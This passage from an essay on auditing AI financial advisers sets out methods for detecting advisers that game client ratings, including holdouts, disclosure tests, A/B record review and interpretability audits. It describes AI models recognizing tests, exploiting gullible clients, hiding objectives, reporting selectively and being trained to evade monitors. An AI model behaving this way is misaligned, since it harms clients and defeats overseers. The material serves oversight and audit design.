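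One wrong answer might only show incompetence, so the auditor presents the same financial facts as two kinds of client. One asks about fees, and the other says she is hopeless with money and trusts the adviser completely. An incompetent adviser should fail both about equally often. If it is wrong 10% of the time with the first client and 15% with the second, gaming is a better explanation. The auditor needs about 700 conversations with each to have a good chance of telling that gap from luck. Software can hold the conversations cheaply, so most of the cost is paying experts to write the cases and agree on the answers.

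The provider can defeat this audit by working out which clients are fake. A week-old account with no transactions and a neatly worded question would stand out. Accounts with real bank histories are harder to detect but take months to prepare. The method also covers only questions with settled answers, so an adviser could be honest about credit cards and still exploit its clients on questions where experts disagree, such as how much risk to take.

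### Taking the adviser away

To learn whether an AI financial adviser helps people, an auditor can compare its clients with similar people who don't have it. If there is a waiting list, the auditor can give a random half of the applicants access now and the rest in a year, and track everyone's finances through bank records. If clients love the adviser but end the year no better off than the people still waiting, they are rating it highly for some reason other than financial benefit.

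The drawback is that savings data are noisy, so the audit needs many people. If the yearly change in people's savings typically varies by $10,000 and the adviser adds $500, the auditor needs about 6,300 people in each of the two groups to detect the difference. At $50 a person, collecting their records would cost about $630,000, or 0.7% of the adviser's annual revenue. Fees and interest payments vary much less than savings, so comparing those would take fewer people, but it would miss more of what matters to customers.

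Taking the adviser away from existing clients can measure dependence as well as benefit. Suppose applicants still on the waiting list pay 4% of their bills late, current clients 2%, and clients randomly chosen to lose the adviser 7%. The adviser seems to prevent five late payments per 100 bills when current clients are compared with those who lost it, but only two when they are compared with applicants who never had it. The difference of three may be due to dependence, because clients who let the adviser track their bills got out of the habit of doing it themselves.

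The deactivation experiments on social media lasted weeks. An audit of that length might detect late bills but not the cost of an expensive fund. A provider could also pass by moving clients into riskier investments, which would raise their balances in a good year, so the auditor has to compare risk as well as savings. The provider has few other ways to cheat because the auditor draws the lots and the banks supply the results.

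### Asking again once the results are in

Auditors could also tell clients how the advice turned out and then ask for their opinions, as researchers did with the shopping assistant. A year after the advice, each client could get a statement of what she paid, what she earned, and what a cheaper fund with the same risk would have earned, and then say whether she approves of the advice.

Without the comparison, the survey would mostly measure the stock market, because clients would judge the advice by how the market did that year rather than by its quality. A large fall in approval after people read the comparison would suggest gaming. The auditor should also survey former clients, since much lower approval among them would suggest gaming too. The audit is fairly cheap but takes a year. A provider could weaken it by sending cheerful messages the week before the survey or by persuading the auditor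 to choose a flattering comparison fund.

### The disclosure test

An auditor who already knows what the adviser does needn't wait for the consequences. The disclosure test tells some clients what the adviser did, and compares their approval with that of clients who weren't told:

1. The auditor picks a random sample of clients and splits it in half by lot.
2. One half reads a page, written by the auditor, about what the adviser recommended, what the provider earned from it, which messages it sent to influence how clients felt, and what the alternatives would have cost.
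3. The other half reads an equally long page about something neutral, such as account security, because any official-looking notice may make people warier.
4. Everybody answers the same question about whether they approve of how the adviser has handled their money.

Suppose two providers, North and South, both have 4.8 stars. The auditor samples 1,000 clients of each and gets these results:

| | North | South |
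|---|---|---|
| Approve, not told | 90% | 90% |
| Approve, told | 86% | 54% |
| Fall in approval | 4 points | 36 points |
| Likely range of the true fall | 0 to 8 | 31 to 41 |

Chance could explain most or all of North's fall. At South, at least 36 of every 90 approving clients approved only because they didn't know what the adviser was doing. The true number is higher if knowing would have moved some other clients from disapproval to approval. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to applying the definition of genuine service, because it tests whether informed people approve. People can say they disapprove without giving anything up, so the auditor should also let everyone cancel with one click and compare how many in each half do.

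A fall in approval can also come from a badly written page. Suppose North hides daily losses so that clients won't panic and sell at the bottom. This is perception management, but it has a real benefit, and many clients would endorse it if they knew the reason. Clients who read only that "the adviser conceals your losses" would be furious. Somebody at North should be able to review the page and suggest corrections before it goes out, but not have the final word. Approval can also be too high, even at 54%, because people who have trusted an adviser for years may defend their choice.

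The survey is cheap to run, but knowing what to disclose is harder, because an auditor can't disclose a tactic that nobody has found. A provider can defeat the test by hiding its tactics, or by burying a vague description in its terms and conditions and claiming that everyone has already been told. Disclosure helped buyers in the laboratory markets, but the experimenter guaranteed that it was true.

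### Auditing the optimizer

To find the tactics, an auditor can examine what the provider has been optimizing, starting with the training records. If the adviser learned mainly from ratings given at the end of each conversation, the auditor has reason to suspect gaming but can't prove it, since what pleases a client often also helps her.

Records of A/B tests are more revealing because they show what the provider did when its goals conflicted. Suppose it ran 200 tests last year, and in 15 of them the new version raised renewals but also raised the fees that clients paid. If the provider released 14 of those 15 versions, it has been choosing renewals over its clients' money, even if nobody decided to. The review takes little work once the auditor has access. But a provider that never measures clients' fees will have no such conflicts on record, so the auditor should treat the missing measurement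 as a warning sign.

Auditors also depend on the provider to tell them which records exist. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models somebody who pays an agent for a task without knowing that a useful measure of the task's difficulty exists. The agent does better by revealing measures that identify the most expensive tasks and concealing those that identify the easiest. For example, a university would tell a government funder how many low-income students it admits but not how much it expects from private donors.

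The model is about payment, but the adviser would have similar reasons to be selective about what it reports in an audit. It would readily report how many clients arrived with heavy debts, which excuses poor results, but might not mention how many have employers who top up their pensions, which improves their finances whatever the adviser recommends. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything in the provider's database before accepting its choice of statistics.

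The provider's averages can also hide the mistreatment of a few people, like the 2% of gameable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. To check for this, the auditor can rerun real conversations, with the clients' permission, and change one detail, such as describing a client as easily reassured instead of as someone who checks every statement. If the recommended fund changes too, the adviser is treating gullible clients differently. It may identify them from their spelling or spending rather than from an explicit label, so the auditor should swap whole histories as well as labels. A random sample of 700 clients would include only about 14 from a vulnerable 2%, so the auditor has to seek them out.

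### Looking inside the model

Company records won't help if nobody at the company knows what the adviser has learned. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could discover what a model had learned by examining the model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models wrongly favour, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

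Three of the teams could inspect the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data for odd patterns, questioned the model, and used tools that pick out concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. An outsider who tests the financial adviser through its app has the same limited access. The successful teams also knew there was something to find, an advantage that a real auditor lacks.

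Newer tools may reduce auditors' need for training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a target model's internal activity in words, and another to rebuild that activity from the description alone. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the description must have captured much of it. AI auditing agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

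If the adviser was warmly recommending a fund while its internal activity translated as "client unlikely to compare fees", the auditor would have an excellent lead, but not proof. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. The researchers confirmed their case studies by independent methods, and an auditor would have to do the same.

A simpler technique is to compare the adviser's model before and after the provider trained it on client feedback. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison neuron by neuron in other models, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had added. They also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, a provider that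 says it has trained a sales tactic out of its adviser may have only made the tactic harder to trigger.

Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but in December 2026 its interpretability team said these tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also says the need for them is growing because capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. An auditor who reads only the adviser's answers and written reasoning will therefore miss more as models improve.

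This kind of audit is expensive for an outsider because it needs specialists and full access to the model. A provider could defeat it by training the adviser until the monitor stops finding anything, which might make the adviser honest or only teach it to evade the monitor.

### Standard tests, and products that recognize them

Auditors could save money by giving every chatbot the same test. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of bad behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend to keep the user around, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarizing it). They gave the prompts to 14 models and used other language models to judge the replies.

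On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt tested for, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. These figures don't show how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to provoke them. There was also some bias in the judging. On how far models favoured their makers' products, Google's Gemini rated Gemini models more leniently than the other judges did.

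For the financial adviser, favouring the developer's products would mean recommending the provider's own funds, and sneaking might mean summarizing a fund's terms without the exit charge. A high score on prompts like these would be useful evidence and easy to collect. But Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test commercial chatbots with the private instructions companies give them. An auditor who tested only the adviser's underlying model would miss an instruction to mention the commission-paying fund first.

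All 14 models are now old, and researchers have since extended the list of behaviours. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) sorts them into five broad categories and eleven narrower ones, for a study of how users perceive and respond to them. One of these behaviours is prolonging a conversation unnecessarily while seeming helpful. This would be hard to catch with DarkBench's single prompts, because it takes several turns to see that a conversation should have ended.

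A fixed test can also fail because the product being tested recognizes it and behaves differently. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized the official emissions test, partly from the car's steering and speed. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Owners had no way of noticing. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

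A dishonest provider could program its AI adviser to recommend a cheap fund to any account that looks like an auditor's. AI models can also recognize tests without being programmed to. To avoid tipping off the adviser, auditors can examine advice it has already given to real clients, using transcripts and bank records that the clients agree to share.

### Who hires the auditor

A provider that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors each year to measure their pollution. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.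 Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because very low ones would have looked suspicious.

For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work.
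- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. Accurate reports exposed those plants to the regulator's harshest penalties, which were reserved for plants far above the limit.

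Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Because the four changes were introduced together, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most, though Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. Random checks do little good if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and a higher fee without checks would make lying more profitable. The old system already had some familiar safeguards, including a ban on keeping the same audit firm for more than three years in a row and the regulator's power to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

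AI advisers could pay into a similar fund, and a second team could repeat a fifth of each auditor's tests. The repeat tests would work best on fees, A/B records and test questions with settled answers. They would work less well on advice that calls for judgement, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a 60-year-old should own shares, while two engineers who sample the same chimney should get nearly the same reading.

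### What the law lets an auditor see

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders unusually good access to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms and search engines must assess the risks they pose to society and undergo independent audits. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data, which can include A/B test results, to study those risks. They could use this data to check whether a platform kept releasing changes that raised engagement but harmed users. But the law doesn't let researchers order a platform to withdraw its service from a random group of users or to tell some users what it has been doing. A stand-alone financial adviser would probably fall outside these rules because it gives private advice and doesn't host other people's posts.

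Illinois has gone furthest in the United States toward requiring audits. A law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. It covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The adviser's provider, with revenue of $90 million, is too small to be covered, but the company that trained the underlying model might be.

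Even then, the audit would check only whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly means following its own published safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines that framework as a set of procedures for managing "catastrophic risks". An auditor would have grounds to ask how the developer prevents a model from escaping oversight, but not whether the model flatters people into buying expensive funds.

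The auditor can see all the materials it needs, but the public gets a summary and a redacted report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. To protect the auditor's independence, the law prohibits the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and the auditor's pay from depending on its findings, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). But the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

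Companies can offer more access than the law requires. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would study safety practices, incidents and the pace of AI research, but the same access would be enough to review training signals and A/B tests. Because this access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it when the findings become embarrassing and outsiders most need it.

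Financial regulators can already inspect the books of registered investment advisers, and could also ask for A/B test records and fee comparisons. AI tutors and companions generally have no regulator with comparable powers.

### When the provider knows the method

An obvious objection to all of this is that an audit measure is just another proxy. Once a provider knows how auditors will judge it, Goodhart's law should apply to the audit as it did to the stars. How badly it applies depends on the cheapest way to pass:

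| Method | Cheapest way to pass if the provider knows the method | Does that help clients? |
|---|---|---|
| Published test questions | Train on the questions | A little |
| Secret questions from test accounts | Detect the accounts | No |
| Review of A/B tests | Stop measuring what happens to clients | No |
| Inspection of the model | Train it until the monitor finds nothing | Perhaps |
| Approval after results arrive | Give advice that beats the comparison fund | Mostly |
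| Disclosure test | Drop the tactics clients object to, or hide them | Yes, unless hiding works |
| Random holdout | Improve the finances that the auditor measures | Yes, if the measures are good |

Published tests become unreliable fastest. Kran and colleagues suggest training models on their benchmark, DarkBench, to remove the behaviour it measures. This may help, but a low score afterwards no longer shows how the model behaves elsewhere. An auditor can estimate how well the improvement carries over by writing new questions of the same kind. If training cuts the adviser's failures from 40% to 5% on the public questions but only from 40% to 30% on the new ones, most of the improvement was specific to the test.

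The random holdout and the disclosure test hold up better because the provider gains little from knowing about them. A provider that knows the auditor will compare its clients' fees, debts and savings with those of people on the waiting list still has to lower the fees or reduce the debts to do well in the comparison. The auditor chooses the clients at random from the provider's real customers, so there are no fake accounts to detect, and treating every client well just in case would be too expensive for a provider that doesn't already do so. A provider that expects a disclosure test could tell all its clients plainly about the commission in advance. Approval would then hardly fall during the test, because clients already knew about the commission and had stayed.

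These audits needn't be constant. Frik and colleagues point out that audits take too much time and money to run continuously, while user feedback arrives all the time. A provider can keep using ratings to catch crashes, rude replies and other failures that clients notice, and run audits at random intervals to catch the rest. In Gujarat, the auditors knew that engineers would repeat one in five of their readings, and the threat worked because they didn't know which readings would be repeated.

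The less likely an audit is to catch gaming, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. Suppose gaming earns the adviser an extra $10 million a year, an audit takes place in one year out of five, and it detects gaming 80% of the time. The chance of getting caught in any year is 16%, so gaming remains profitable unless the penalty exceeds $62.5 million. Halving the frequency of audits would double the penalty needed.

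Even a good holdout omits some outcomes. An adviser judged only on its clients' savings might frighten them into putting off dental care. The auditor can guard against this by publishing a long list of outcomes, including debts, fees, late bills, worry about money and skipped medical care, and scoring the provider on a few drawn at random after the year ends. The provider would know every outcome that might count against it, but not which ones it could safely neglect.
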